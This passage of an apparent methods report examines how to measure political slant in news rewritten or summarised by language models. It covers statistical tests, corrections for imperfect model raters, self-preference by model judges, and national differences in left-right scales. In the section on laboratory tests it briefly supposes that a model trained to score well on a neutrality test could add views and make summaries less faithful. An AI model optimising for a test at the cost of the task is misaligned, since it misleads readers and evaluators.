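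Raters should not know which model wrote a text, or whether it is an original. Edge's rewrites often open by promising a "clear, concise summary", which would identify the model, so the researcher should delete such openings. The same raters should then score the originals and rewrites, mixed in random order, on the same scale. The researcher should also repeat the analysis on a second scale, as Jo and colleagues advise.

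Kennedy and colleagues followed part of this design, but they compared each faithful summary with its article's AllSides label rather than with the same rater's label for the article. The five commercial models' faithful scores were within 3.3 points of each other, and each had a margin of error of about three points, so the models can't be ranked with any confidence.

Some researchers show raters two rewrites side by side and ask which is more slanted, but the order can strongly affect the answer. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), open models chose the better of two chatbot answers, and swapping the order reversed the verdict for 55.4 per cent of the pairs. Choosing at random would reverse only half the verdicts, so these models were partly choosing by position. Showing each pair in both orders cancels out this effect, though a reversed verdict then counts as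 a tie and doesn't show which text is more slanted.

### Two averages of zero

If left, centre and right are coded as −1, 0 and 1, comparing models by their average change in rating can be misleading. The table gives invented results for 100 original headlines of each slant.

| Original → rewrite | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Left → left | 95 | 60 |
| Left → centre | 5 | 40 |
| Centre → left | 20 | 5 |
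| Centre → centre | 60 | 90 |
| Centre → right | 20 | 5 |
| Right → centre | 5 | 40 |
| Right → right | 95 | 60 |
| Average change | 0 | 0 |

Both averages are zero because moves to the left and right cancel out. But model A adds slant to 40 of the 100 centre headlines and removes almost none, while model B removes slant from 80 of the 200 slanted headlines and adds it to ten. A table of moves between categories shows this difference and doesn't require the categories to be equally spaced.

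It also lets a publisher adjust the result to its own news. On this balanced set, A keeps the original label for 83 per cent of headlines and B for 70 per cent, so A looks more faithful. But GPT-5.2 rated 61 per cent of the articles in the browser audit as centre, and with the audit's mix of labels, B would keep 78 per cent and A 74 per cent. The balanced set is right for measuring each kind of move, but the publisher should weight the moves by how often each kind of headline appears on its site.

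### Tests for ordered categories

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether changes go mostly one way. It takes the change for each headline, drops the zeros and ranks the rest by size, ignoring direction. It then adds up the ranks for each direction. If the model has no tendency either way, the two sums should be about equal.

The researcher chooses what counts as a direction. On the left–right scores, neither invented model would show any effect. On distance from the centre, model B moves 80 headlines closer and ten further away, while model A moves ten closer and 40 further away. To compare the models directly, the researcher can subtract B's distance from the centre from A's for each headline and run the same test on the differences.

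The test doesn't completely avoid the spacing problem, because on a five-point scale it gives every one-step move the same rank. With thousands of texts, it will also detect tiny shifts. Xia and colleagues used it on their slant ratings and found a statistically significant reduction (p < 0.001), but with 13,777 articles, a very small reduction would also have been significant.

Ordered logistic regression can account for topic, length and outlet at the same time. It assumes that each text has a position on a continuous line from left to right. Two cut-points, which can be any distance apart, divide the line into left, centre and right. The regression estimates how far each factor moves a text along the line, usually as an odds ratio. A ratio of 1.5 for model A would mean that the odds of a rating further to the right are 1.5 times as high for A's rewrites as for B's.

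The basic regression assumes that a model pushes all texts in the same direction. A model that pulls both sides towards the centre breaks this assumption, and its two effects cancel as they did in the averages. Estimating a separate effect for left, centre and right originals (an interaction, in statistical terms) solves this. When a model rewrites each headline several times, the regression also needs a term for the headline, so that it doesn't treat the rewrites as independent.

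Xia and colleagues used a simpler, related method, a logistic regression on whether a summary was less slanted than its article, with an interaction between the browser and the article's slant. Edge's odds of reducing the slant were about 1.4 times Chrome's for a given left-leaning article and about seven times Chrome's for a given right-leaning one. This supports the earlier finding about Edge after controlling for topic, outlet and article length. However, the regression covered only slanted articles, so it could not measure the slant that a browser adds.

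### Correcting for what the rater misses

Suppose a rater catches 60 per cent of slanted texts and clears 95 per cent of neutral ones. It labels 20 per cent of model A's rewrites as slanted, and 12 per cent of model B's. The observed share is made up of slanted texts that the rater caught and neutral texts that it wrongly flagged:

observed = true × caught + (1 − true) × (1 − cleared)

Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

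true = (observed + cleared − 1) / (caught + cleared − 1)

For model A, that is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.55, or 27 per cent. For model B, it is 0.07 / 0.55, or 13 per cent.

But the rater may not detect slant equally well in both models' texts. Suppose B writes smoother prose, and the rater catches only 40 per cent of its slanted texts. B's true share of slanted texts is then 0.07 / 0.35, or 20 per cent.

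| | Observed | Corrected, same accuracy for both | Corrected, rater catches only 40% for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| Model B | 12% | 13% | 20% |
| Gap in points | 8 | 15 | 7 |

The gap has halved without any change to the labels. If the rater detected fewer than about 31 per cent of B's slanted texts, B would be the more slanted model.

Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to model raters. The correction divides by Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one that guesses, so a small J magnifies errors. Here J is 0.55, which nearly doubles the margin of error on each observed share. The rater's accuracy is also an estimate. If the 60 per cent came from a check on 50 slanted texts, the real figure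 could be anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent, which would put A's true share between 22 and 36 per cent.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested such corrections on exam questions, where the right answers are known. In biology, Gemma 3 12B beat Qwen 2.5 7B by 4.8 percentage points when scored against those answers, but a model rater, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of figures for the rater's accuracy put Gemma 33 points behind. The rater barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (J was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen), so the shared figures were badly wrong for at least one model. Using separate figures for each model avoided a confidently wrong result, but the confidence interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

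A method called PPI++ did better. It estimates slant from human labels and uses the model rater only to adjust that estimate. For example, people might label 200 of A's rewrites and find 25 per cent slanted. The model rater labels 18 per cent of the same 200 as slanted, and 20 per cent of all 2,000 rewrites. This suggests that the 200 had slightly less slant than the full set, so the method raises the human figure by up to two points, depending on how well the rater tracks people's judgements. If it tracks them poorly, the method makes almost no adjustment.

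PPI++ was the most dependable method in Fiedler's tests, but it estimated Gemma's lead in biology at about 14 points when the real lead was under five. It also requires human labels for each model's output, which doubles the labelling for a two-model comparison. This is hard to avoid, because using one correction for both models can mislead even when the rater's accuracy does not differ clearly between them. In mathematics, it produced a false lead for Qwen when the two models were practically tied.

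Fiedler studied yes-or-no labels, but slant has a direction, so a researcher also needs to know how often the rater detects left slant and right slant separately. A rater that recognises loaded left-wing language more easily than loaded right-wing language will make a right-leaning model look less biased than it is.

### Noise that looks like neutralising

Rater error can also make slant appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose that 30 per cent of 1,000 original headlines are slanted, and that the rater correctly labels 80 per cent of the slanted headlines and 95 per cent of the rest. The rewriting changes the words but not the slant of any headline, and the rater's mistakes on the two versions are independent.

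| True slant | Headlines | Labelled slanted, then neutral | Labelled neutral, then slanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted | 300 | 300 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 48 | 300 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 48 |
| Neutral | 700 | 700 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 33 | 700 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 33 |
| All | 1,000 | 81 | 81 |

The rater labels 275 of the originals as slanted (240 correctly and 35 by mistake) and the other 725 as neutral. Although the model has done nothing, a study would therefore find that it neutralised 81 of 275 slanted headlines, or 30 per cent, and added slant to 81 of 725 neutral ones, or 11 per cent. These rates would make it look like a useful neutralising tool.

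The two percentages differ only because there are more neutral headlines to divide by. The flows are equal, because a rater that makes the same kinds of mistake on both versions is equally likely to err in either order. Only unequal flows are evidence of real change. McNemar's test checks for unequal flows by squaring the difference between them and dividing by their sum. A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time.

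For an average browser, the browser audit's totals of about 1,650 reductions in slant and 440 additions are far too unequal to be chance. But if all 440 additions were rating errors, we should expect about 440 of the reductions to be errors too. That would leave about 1,210 real reductions, or 22 per cent of the slanted articles instead of 31 per cent. If the lower published rate for added slant were right, there would be only about 220 additions, and the imbalance would be even greater.

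Some of those 1,650 articles became less extreme without reaching the centre, so the number of centre labels is a clearer measure. Compared with the original articles, Edge's summaries had 1,922 more centre labels, Chrome's 969 and Comet's 261. Even Comet's gain is too large to be explained by chance, but systematic error could still have contributed to it.

The flows are equal only if the rater detects slant as well in rewrites as in originals. Suppose the rater in the example caught 80 per cent of slanted originals but only 60 per cent of slanted rewrites. It would then count 129 headlines as neutralised and 69 as newly slanted, even though there was again no real change. If about 5,400 articles in the audit were truly slanted, GPT-5.2 could have produced Comet's whole gain by missing slant in summaries five percentage points more often than in articles. The difference would have to be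 18 points for Chrome and 36 for Edge.

A five-point difference is quite plausible, because GPT-5.2 was instructed to ignore views that a text merely describes, and the validation sample of 100 texts is too small to rule it out. A 36-point difference is much less plausible. The audit therefore gives strong evidence that Edge reduces slant, reasonable evidence that Chrome does, and very little evidence that Comet does.

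Researchers could check for this problem by including rewrites by human editors who took care to preserve the slant. If the rater's scores imply that these editors neutralised far more headlines than they slanted, the rater is at fault.

### When the rater is a relative

A model used as a rater may treat a text differently because it comes from the rater's own developer. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude models tended to give higher scores to answers from their own families, while Llama and Mistral models did not. The effects were small, but similar in size to the gap between some leading models.

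A rater's preference for its own model family is easy to measure wrongly, since a rater from a strong family may prefer that family's answers simply because they are better. Awuni and colleagues had four families of open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, judge pairs of answers from all four. Qwen had a bias of 16 points and Yi had none when bias was measured by how much each rater preferred its own family's answers to the others. The researchers then compared how different raters judged the same answers. Yi's answers got 49.7 per cent support from the Yi rater and 42.1 per cent from the other three, a lift of 7.6 points, and Qwen's lift was the same size. All four families favoured their own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

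Raters may prefer text from their own model family partly because it is familiar. Such text was about twice as predictable to the rater per word, and allowing for this reduced the measured preference by 61 per cent. These raters were judging quality, not slant, so the effect may differ in size for ratings of slant. But a rater might well treat familiar phrasing as the normal way to put something, and so miss slant in text from its own family.

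A comparison of two models should therefore use raters from both families, and ideally a third from neither. In this invented example, the figures are the share of rewrites that each rater labels as slanted:

| | Model A's rewrites | Model B's rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Rater from A's family | 14% | 20% |
| Rater from B's family | 18% | 16% |

Each rater scores its related model as less slanted, so a study with only one of them would report a winner with unjustified confidence. Each model gets a four-point advantage from its related rater. These advantages are equal, so they cancel when we average the raters' scores, leaving 16 per cent for A and 18 per cent for B. In practice the advantages may differ, so the third rater is useful.

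Gemini 3 Pro rated its own summaries in the study by Kennedy and colleagues. It did not rank itself first, but that doesn't rule out a bias. If it tended to rate its own prose as neutral, it would have labelled too many of its left- and right-steered summaries as centre, which would have lowered its score for following instructions. The browser audit may have a similar problem, because GPT-5.2 rated Edge's summaries, which are written by Copilot, and Microsoft has long relied on OpenAI's models for Copilot. However, a general bias in favour of Edge's prose would not easily explain why the browser softened right-leaning articles much more than left-leaning ones.

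Using another developer's model reduces this problem but may not remove it. Developers train their models on much of the same web text, so raters from different companies can make the same mistakes. Agreement among three of them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three people who worked separately.

### What the laboratories test

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published tests of political neutrality, but neither test asks a model to rewrite a news text.

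Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of help from opposite political positions. The tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes, analysis and opinions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are equally helpful. The scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

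As grader, Claude did not give itself the top score, and Anthropic checked the results by having GPT-5 grade them too. The two graders agreed on 92 per cent of a sample, but most pairs of answers were even-handed, so the graders would often have agreed by chance. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* gives a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The kappa for two Claude models was higher, at 0.76, as might be expected of models from the same family. The graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer merely noted that the issue was complex or one side got noticeably better arguments.

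The comparison with other developers' models also used different set-ups. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their companies' standing instructions, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably affect scores, and that scores can vary between runs by more than the published margins of error. The differences among the top four models are therefore too small to mean much. Anthropic was still reporting a test of political even-handedness in June 2026.

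OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, with five versions for each topic, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 thinking grades the answers for five faults, including personal political opinions and one-sided coverage. The test compares only OpenAI's own models, including GPT-5 thinking itself. GPT-5 thinking was rated less biased than the older models, which may be right, but an outside grader would make the result more convincing. The test leaves out web search, so it doesn't cover how ChatGPT selects and presents current news.

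One-sided coverage is the fault most relevant to rewriting, but in a chatbot answer it means leaving out a legitimate view on the question. A faithful summary of a one-sided column has to leave out such views. A model trained to score well on OpenAI's test could add them and make the summary less faithful, and neither company's test would detect this.

Both methods would be fairly easy to adapt. A laboratory could give its model a left-leaning and a right-leaning report of the same event, ask for a summary of each, and check whether it softened one more than the other.

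## What changes when the country changes?

A laboratory testing its model on a left-leaning and a right-leaning report of the same event must first decide which report is which. That decision depends on the country, because each country's parties and disputes determine what counts as left, centre and right.

### One policy in two countries

In the United States, having the state make sure everyone has health insurance, through a public scheme if necessary, is a Democratic cause, so a headline that takes this goal for granted leans left. A German headline that does the same favours no party, because the main parties all accept public health insurance. The conservative chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced it there in 1883, and most people belong to it.

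Germany already has a mix of public and private insurers, which is roughly what the more modest proposals of the American left would create. Germans argue instead about whether to replace that mix with one public system. Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts*, give a single public healthcare system as an example of a topic at the far left of the German scale.

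### An American prompt and a German headline

Suppose a researcher asks a model to rate the invented German headline "Minister promises to protect public health insurance", using a prompt that defines left by Democratic positions and right by Republican ones. The model will probably answer "left", even if the minister belongs to the Christian Democrats, Germany's main centre-right party. Xia and colleagues had headlines rated for their stance towards each American party, but that method would work no better here, because the correct answer for nearly every German headline is "neutral".

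Removing American parties from the prompt is not enough to make the label "left" fit other countries. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) defines left in general terms, as support for social welfare systems, progressive taxation and policies that reduce economic disparities. Many Christian Democrats would meet at least the first two conditions. The same problem is harder to see in classifiers trained on American texts. In the datasets used in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025), the left class mostly represents liberal ideology and the views of the Democratic Party.

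It might seem that comparing each rewrite with its original would solve this, since the same wrong scale applies to both. But with three categories, the position of the boundaries still matters. Imagine a line from 0 (left) to 10 (right) and a rewrite that moves a headline from 7 to 5.5:

| Scale | Range of the centre | Original (7) | Rewrite (5.5) | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.5 to 6 | right | centre | slant removed |
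| American | 6 to 8 | centre | left | slant added |

The rater has placed both headlines correctly on the line, yet the same rewrite succeeds on one scale and fails on the other.

Moving the American boundaries by a fixed amount wouldn't help either, because the difference between the two countries varies by issue. For decades, German law has in most cases exempted abortion from punishment only in the first 12 weeks and after compulsory counselling. An American rater would probably call that rule conservative. German headlines that accepted the status quo could therefore be rated left on health and right on abortion.

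### Three raters, two British news organisations

Another option is to leave the labels undefined, so that the ratings depend on how each model applies "left" and "right". Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media*, using about 22,000 BBC and Guardian articles from 2020 to 2024 related to the Russia–Ukraine or Israel–Hamas war. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 labelled each article from a prompt without definitions. A version of BERT already trained to classify political bias also labelled the articles.

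The table covers the articles on Israel and the Palestinians. It gives the percentage of articles labelled right minus the percentage labelled left, so a positive number means more articles were labelled right than left.

| | BERT | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, before the war | +21 | −17 | −2 |
| BBC, during the war | +35 | −33 | −7 |
| The Guardian, before the war | −16 | −44 | −19 |
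| The Guardian, during the war | +12 | −57 | −28 |

BERT's labels for The Guardian's coverage went from left to right when the war began, while DeepSeek's labels for the same articles went further left. The paper's abstract concludes that Western media shifted to the left after the two wars broke out, but BERT's labels show a shift to the right in three of the four comparisons and no real change in the fourth.

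These disagreements are about the change between two periods, and a study of rewriting also measures change. If each rater were too far left or right by a constant amount, all three would have found a shift in the same direction. They apparently responded to different things in the articles, some of which became more common once the war started.

Chandra and colleagues had no human labels, so nobody can tell which rater was closest to human judgement. It is unclear what would make a report on a foreign war left-wing, and some of the labels look arbitrary. For instance, DeepSeek labelled a Guardian photo feature about the Finnish–Russian border as right-wing.

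All three raters did agree that The Guardian was to the left of the BBC on both wars. The order of the two outlets is therefore a much more reliable finding than where either one stands or which way it moved.

A rater's country of origin may contribute to such disagreements. *Geopolitical Parallax* (2025) found that Western models rated coverage of Palestine as more subjective than Chinese models did. Origin can't be the whole explanation, though, because BERT and Gemini, both from Google, also disagree.

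### Tying the scale to the country

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by basing the scale on something within the country. There are at least four options.

One is to use the positions of the parties. Before German elections, the Federal Agency for Civic Education asks the parties whether they agree with a list of policy statements, and publishes the answers in an online voting guide called Wahl-O-Mat. This shows which parties are close to each other without anyone having to decide what "left" means. Manifestos are available in more countries, but somebody has to interpret them. *Comparative Insights from 12 Machine Learning Models in Extracting Economic Ideology* (2025) has models label manifesto texts as left-wing, neutral or right-wing on economic policy, then calculates

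score = log((right-wing labels + 0.5) / (left-wing labels + 0.5))

A manifesto with 60 right-wing and 20 left-wing labels scores about 1.1, however many neutral labels it has. The weakness is that the labels still depend on what the model classes as left-wing economics, possibly by American standards.

In expert surveys, political scientists place the parties of their own country on a scale. They can consider what a party does as well as what it promises, but the ratings go out of date between survey rounds and apply to parties rather than texts.

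Local ratings of news outlets are the third option. On the German site Medienkompass, 1,148 people rated 39 newspapers from 1 (extreme left) to 7 (extreme right). Schneider and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between these ratings and those of nine trained researchers. The correlation with Media Bias/Fact Check, an American organisation, was 0.90, though only nine newspapers had numerical scores from both.

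The correlation shows only that an American scale gets the order right in Germany. Researchers who count how many headlines reach the centre also need the scale to put the centre in the right place, which the correlation doesn't show.

The last option is to have local people rate the headlines. They are the most likely to notice that an ordinary-looking phrase is a party slogan, but a balanced panel may be hard to recruit. In the Italian sample of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a large survey of what people want from AI answers, 27 per cent of participants described themselves as left-leaning and 9 per cent as right-leaning. In Brazil, 28 per cent either preferred not to give a position or did not think of themselves in those terms, so a study there that balanced its raters by left and right would have to leave such people out.

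Local raters seem the best choice for headlines. Party positions can serve as a check on whether the panel's centre is roughly where the country's parties would put it.

### Turning German party positions into a score

Schneider and colleagues show how party positions can produce a score for any German text. They place the parties on a semicircle, with Die Linke (The Left) at −90 degrees, the economically liberal FDP at 0 and the radical-right AfD at 90. The Wahl-O-Mat answers determine where the other parties go. The distance between two parties is

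distance = (0.5 × partial disagreements + full disagreements) / all shared questions

A partial disagreement means that one party was neutral and the other was not. The Greens and Die Linke answered 2,111 of the same questions, with 284 partial and 297 full disagreements, which gives a distance of 0.208. The Greens' distance from the FDP is 0.547. Their angle is therefore

−90 × 0.547 / (0.208 + 0.547) = −65 degrees

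The same method puts the Social Democrats at −54 degrees and the Christian Democrats at 38.

Next, the researchers trained language models to predict which parties would approve of a text. Part of the training data came from the Bundestag, the German parliament, whose stenographers record which parties applaud or heckle during a speech. This gave the researchers 32,246 statements labelled with party reactions, without using human annotators. To score a new text, they drew an arrow towards each party, with a length equal to the predicted probability that the party would approve, and added the arrows. They then divided the angle of the combined arrow, in degrees, by 90 to get a score from −1 (left) to 1 (right).

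Their example is a sentence calling for good daycare, all-day schools and flexible working so that families can choose. The model assigns the FDP the highest likelihood of approving (0.45), followed by the Greens (0.28) and Social Democrats (0.27). The score is −0.33 because the FDP's arrow points straight at the centre, while the other two move the score to the left.

To test the method, the researchers averaged the scores of each newspaper's political articles and compared the result with the newspaper's Medienkompass rating. Across 33 newspapers, the best model was off by 0.185 on average, on a scale two points long. Adjusting the party positions to fit the newspapers lowered the error to 0.172, but the comparison was then no longer an independent test. The adjustment also moved the FDP to the right, which suggests that newspaper readers see the party as slightly right of centre.

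This is good accuracy for whole newspapers, but the method does much worse on short texts. On tweets by members of the Bundestag, with the author's party as the reference label, accuracy was 50 to 65 per cent for the shorter tweets and above 80 per cent for those of at least 50 words. Few headlines are that long. Some of the errors may come from the labels, since a politician can write a tweet with no slant, but the method still isn't ready to judge a single rewritten headline.

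To add variety to the training data, the researchers had Llama 3.1 reword every statement in five styles, such as the words of a child or a social media post. They checked a sample for similarity of meaning and concluded that the rewording had introduced no fundamental bias. But this check could easily miss a change in slant, because phrases such as "slashes support" and "reins in spending" are similar in meaning but differ in slant.

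### Two French parties, two different roles

Even a well-anchored scale can fail to capture how the press treats a party. In France, La France insoumise (LFI) is on the radical left and Rassemblement National (RN) is on the radical right, so they are mirror images on a left–right scale. *Conflict or Strategy* (Sobhy, 2026) instead examines the role headlines give each party.

The study covers 28,592 headlines from 25 French-language outlets, published between 2022 and 2025. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 2 answered the same questions about every headline, and the majority answer became the label. The prompt limited the conflict label to headlines with an explicit verb of confrontation, such as "attaque" or "dénonce", directed at a named actor, to keep conflict separate from negative tone.

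Two researchers then coded 400 headlines without seeing the models' answers. The sample was deliberately difficult, with 150 headlines on which the models had disagreed. The last column of the table gives the kappa between the two researchers for each question.

| How the headline presents the party | LFI | RN | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | 13.8% | 8.7% | 0.76 |
| As an electoral or tactical player | 37.2% | 45.9% | 0.81 |
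| As the aggressor | 8.6% | 6.3% | 0.61 |
| As illegitimate | 25.7% | 31.2% | 0.64 |
| As to blame for something | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.52 |

The first two differences are the most reliable. They appeared with all three models and remained after Sobhy allowed for differences between outlets. However, the gap in tactical coverage had almost disappeared by 2025, when Marine Le Pen's conviction turned attention to the courts. The evidence for a difference in legitimacy is much weaker. The three models' answers matched for only 53 per cent of headlines, and Mistral's showed no clear difference between the parties.

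The overall figures for blame are identical because opposite differences in left-leaning and right-leaning outlets cancel out. In the left-leaning *Libération*, the odds that a headline assigned blame were 3.2 times as high for RN as for LFI, while in the right-wing *JDD* they were 0.3 times as high.

LFI led the opposition to the government's pension reform in parliament and on the streets, so headlines that show it in conflict may be accurate. Sobhy can't separate the parties' behaviour from the way the press framed it. A study of rewriting could, because the original and the rewrite report the same events. If only one of them presents LFI as the aggressor, the model has changed the party's role.

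Such a study would need to compare proportional changes rather than percentage-point changes. Suppose a model removed the confrontation from a third of conflict headlines, whichever party they concerned. LFI's share would fall by 4.6 points, from 13.8 to 9.2 per cent, and RN's by 2.9 points, from 8.7 to 5.8 per cent. The larger point drop would make the model seem to favour LFI, although it had treated both parties the same.

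### For or against a policy

*Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) distinguishes a text's left–right leaning from the party it sounds like and from its stance on a particular issue. Stance is the easiest of these to define without reference to American politics. *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025) labels each of 2,000 Korean articles as supporting, neutral towards or opposing one of 47 issues, and labels the headlines separately.

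One of the issues was a ban on dog meat. A headline about animal rights groups welcoming the ban counts as supportive, and one that quotes a worried seller of dog-meat soup counts as oppositional. The headline "Ban on Dog Meat Consumption: 'A Historic Victory' vs 'Awaiting Constitutional Appeal'" is neutral. The stance in all three depends mostly on who gets quoted, so a search for loaded verbs would miss it.

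The two annotators agreed well, with alphas from 0.68 to 0.84 for the articles and their parts. Judging an article's stance on a specific issue is probably easier than placing it on a general left–right scale. The researchers also kept only analysis and opinion, where a stance is easier to find than in straight news. Even so, half of the headlines were neutral, compared with a third of the articles, so the headline often doesn't reveal the article's stance.

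Models labelled headlines less accurately than the annotators' agreement might suggest. The best, Gemini 2.0 Flash with six examples in its prompt, labelled 70 per cent correctly, while always answering "neutral" would be correct for about half. On whole articles, the same model with a more ordinary prompt labelled 128 of 323 supportive articles neutral. This looks like centre-collapse again, on a scale unrelated to left and right.

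Stance labels can be translated into left and right, but only one issue at a time. In Korea, support for abolishing the Ministry of Gender Equality and Family is a conservative position, while support for the labour-friendly "Yellow Envelope" bill is a progressive one. Lee, Choi and colleagues translated the labels by hand when they needed political categories. It is often better to keep the stance labels. If a model made every headline sound more supportive, headlines about abolishing the ministry would move right and headlines about the bill would move left, so a left–right average might show no change, while the stance labels would show the shift.

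The method needs an issue that the researcher can state in advance, so it is of little use for headlines about scandals or personalities. In a country with many parties, reporting results for each party may be more informative. *Polistemics* (2026), which evaluates models as sources of political information, does this for Germany by comparing each party's result with the average for the others. This can reveal that a model treats one party badly even if it is fair to the left and right as a whole.

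*Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) studies headlines from China, where parties don't compete for power. It rates how strongly each headline is framed, but not which political side it favours. Its five-level scale runs from objective description to several kinds of manipulation at once. In a set of 63,926 headlines, the top two levels accounted for 17.2 per cent of those from Jingchu Net, 10.1 per cent from China News Service and 6.8 per cent from Xinhua. A similar scale could show that a rewrite is less manipulative than the original, but not whom the manipulation had helped.

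### Does the language of the prompt matter?

Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, tested whether the language of the prompt affects how models rate news outlets. They asked three models, in both English and German, to rate the political bias and credibility of 27 American and 20 German outlets. They worded the question in two ways and ran each prompt ten times.

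The choice of model mattered much more than the language. Mixtral 8x7B gave its most common answer 98 per cent of the time, Llama 3.3 70B 95 per cent and GPT-OSS-120B 87 per cent. Llama was slightly more consistent in German, and the other two in English. Language had almost no effect on how closely the ratings matched those of Media Bias/Fact Check, except that GPT-OSS was somewhat more accurate in English when rating factual reporting.

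The models' bias ratings correlated with Media Bias/Fact Check's at 0.83 to 0.85 for American outlets and 0.93 to 0.97 for German ones. However, the models received only the outlets' names, so their ratings reflected reputations rather than the content of articles. GPT-OSS and Llama sometimes mentioned Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides in their explanations. Wenzel Neves and colleagues warn that Media Bias/Fact Check's American scale may fit German politics poorly.

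The language of the prompt may also affect a model's recall of a reputation less than it affects the model's writing. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave five models the same political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. All five stayed on the economic left, but some models' positions changed considerably between languages, while Qwen 2.5's hardly changed. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found framing that matched the Chinese state's position in 16 per cent of answers to Chinese prompts and 6 per cent of answers to English ones. The rate was higher in Chinese for every model tested.

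Neither study involved rewriting, but both give good reason to test models in the language the news is written in. Translating the headlines into English first would also replace the words whose slant the researcher wants to measure.

### Rewriting outside the United States

There is very little evidence on rewriting. No published study seems to have had several models rewrite the same headlines from one country outside the United States and compared the slant of the results, whether in one language or several. Material for such studies is becoming available, including *You Are What You Read* (2026), a Hindi dataset of bias in Indian political news.

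The nearest comparison is in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026), in which four models wrote neutral headlines about United Nations resolutions that had failed to pass. Each headline got a positive score if it was closer to a version that supported a country's position, and a negative score if it was closer to one that opposed it. The table gives the average scores for the two countries with the clearest pattern.

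| Model | Russia | France |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-S | −0.037 | +0.039 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.029 | +0.027 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.028 | +0.024 |
| Qwen3 | −0.018 | +0.021 |

All four models leaned slightly against Russia and slightly towards France, and Mistral leaned the most in both cases. However, the models were summarising diplomatic texts, not rewriting news. The scores are for countries, so they don't measure how a model would treat the parties within France.

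*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) evaluates summaries of European Parliament debates by whether they represent speakers equally accurately, regardless of party, language or place in the speaking order. The same test would work for news articles that quote several parties, and it needs no left–right scale.

Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, tried to make the rater itself less American. Nine models wrote articles from journalists' summaries of 2,100 published articles, and the researchers calculated

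change in slant = (P(right) − P(left)) for the model's article − (P(right) − P(left)) for the original

Here P is the probability that a trained classifier gives to each label. The training data combined AllSides articles with German news in English translation. The resulting scale is less American but still not German, because "left" now covers two national meanings. The researchers trained two classifiers, and because one erred to the left and the other to the right, they averaged the two.

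### What a national ranking can claim

A well-designed study of German headlines could show, for example, that a balanced German panel judged model B to have removed more slant from those headlines than model A did. That would be useful to a German publisher, but it would not show that B is more neutral than A in France or Korea, even if the study were large and its raters reliable.

Models differ in how much their behaviour changes with the language, and slant takes different forms from country to country. A model that is good at replacing confrontational verbs might do well on French headlines about LFI but fail on Korean headlines where the stance comes from the choice of quotation. A model may also have learned to respond to particular parties. Edge softened right-leaning American articles far more than left-leaning ones, but nobody knows whether it would treat Christian Democrats as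 it treats Republicans.

Researchers could find out which of these reasons matters most by changing one thing at a time. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asks models the same political questions in the four national languages of one country, so the language changes while the country stays the same. A rewriting study could do this with headlines, then compare headlines from Germany and Austria, which share a language but have different parties. If the models' ranking changed only in the second comparison, national politics would be a more likely cause than language.
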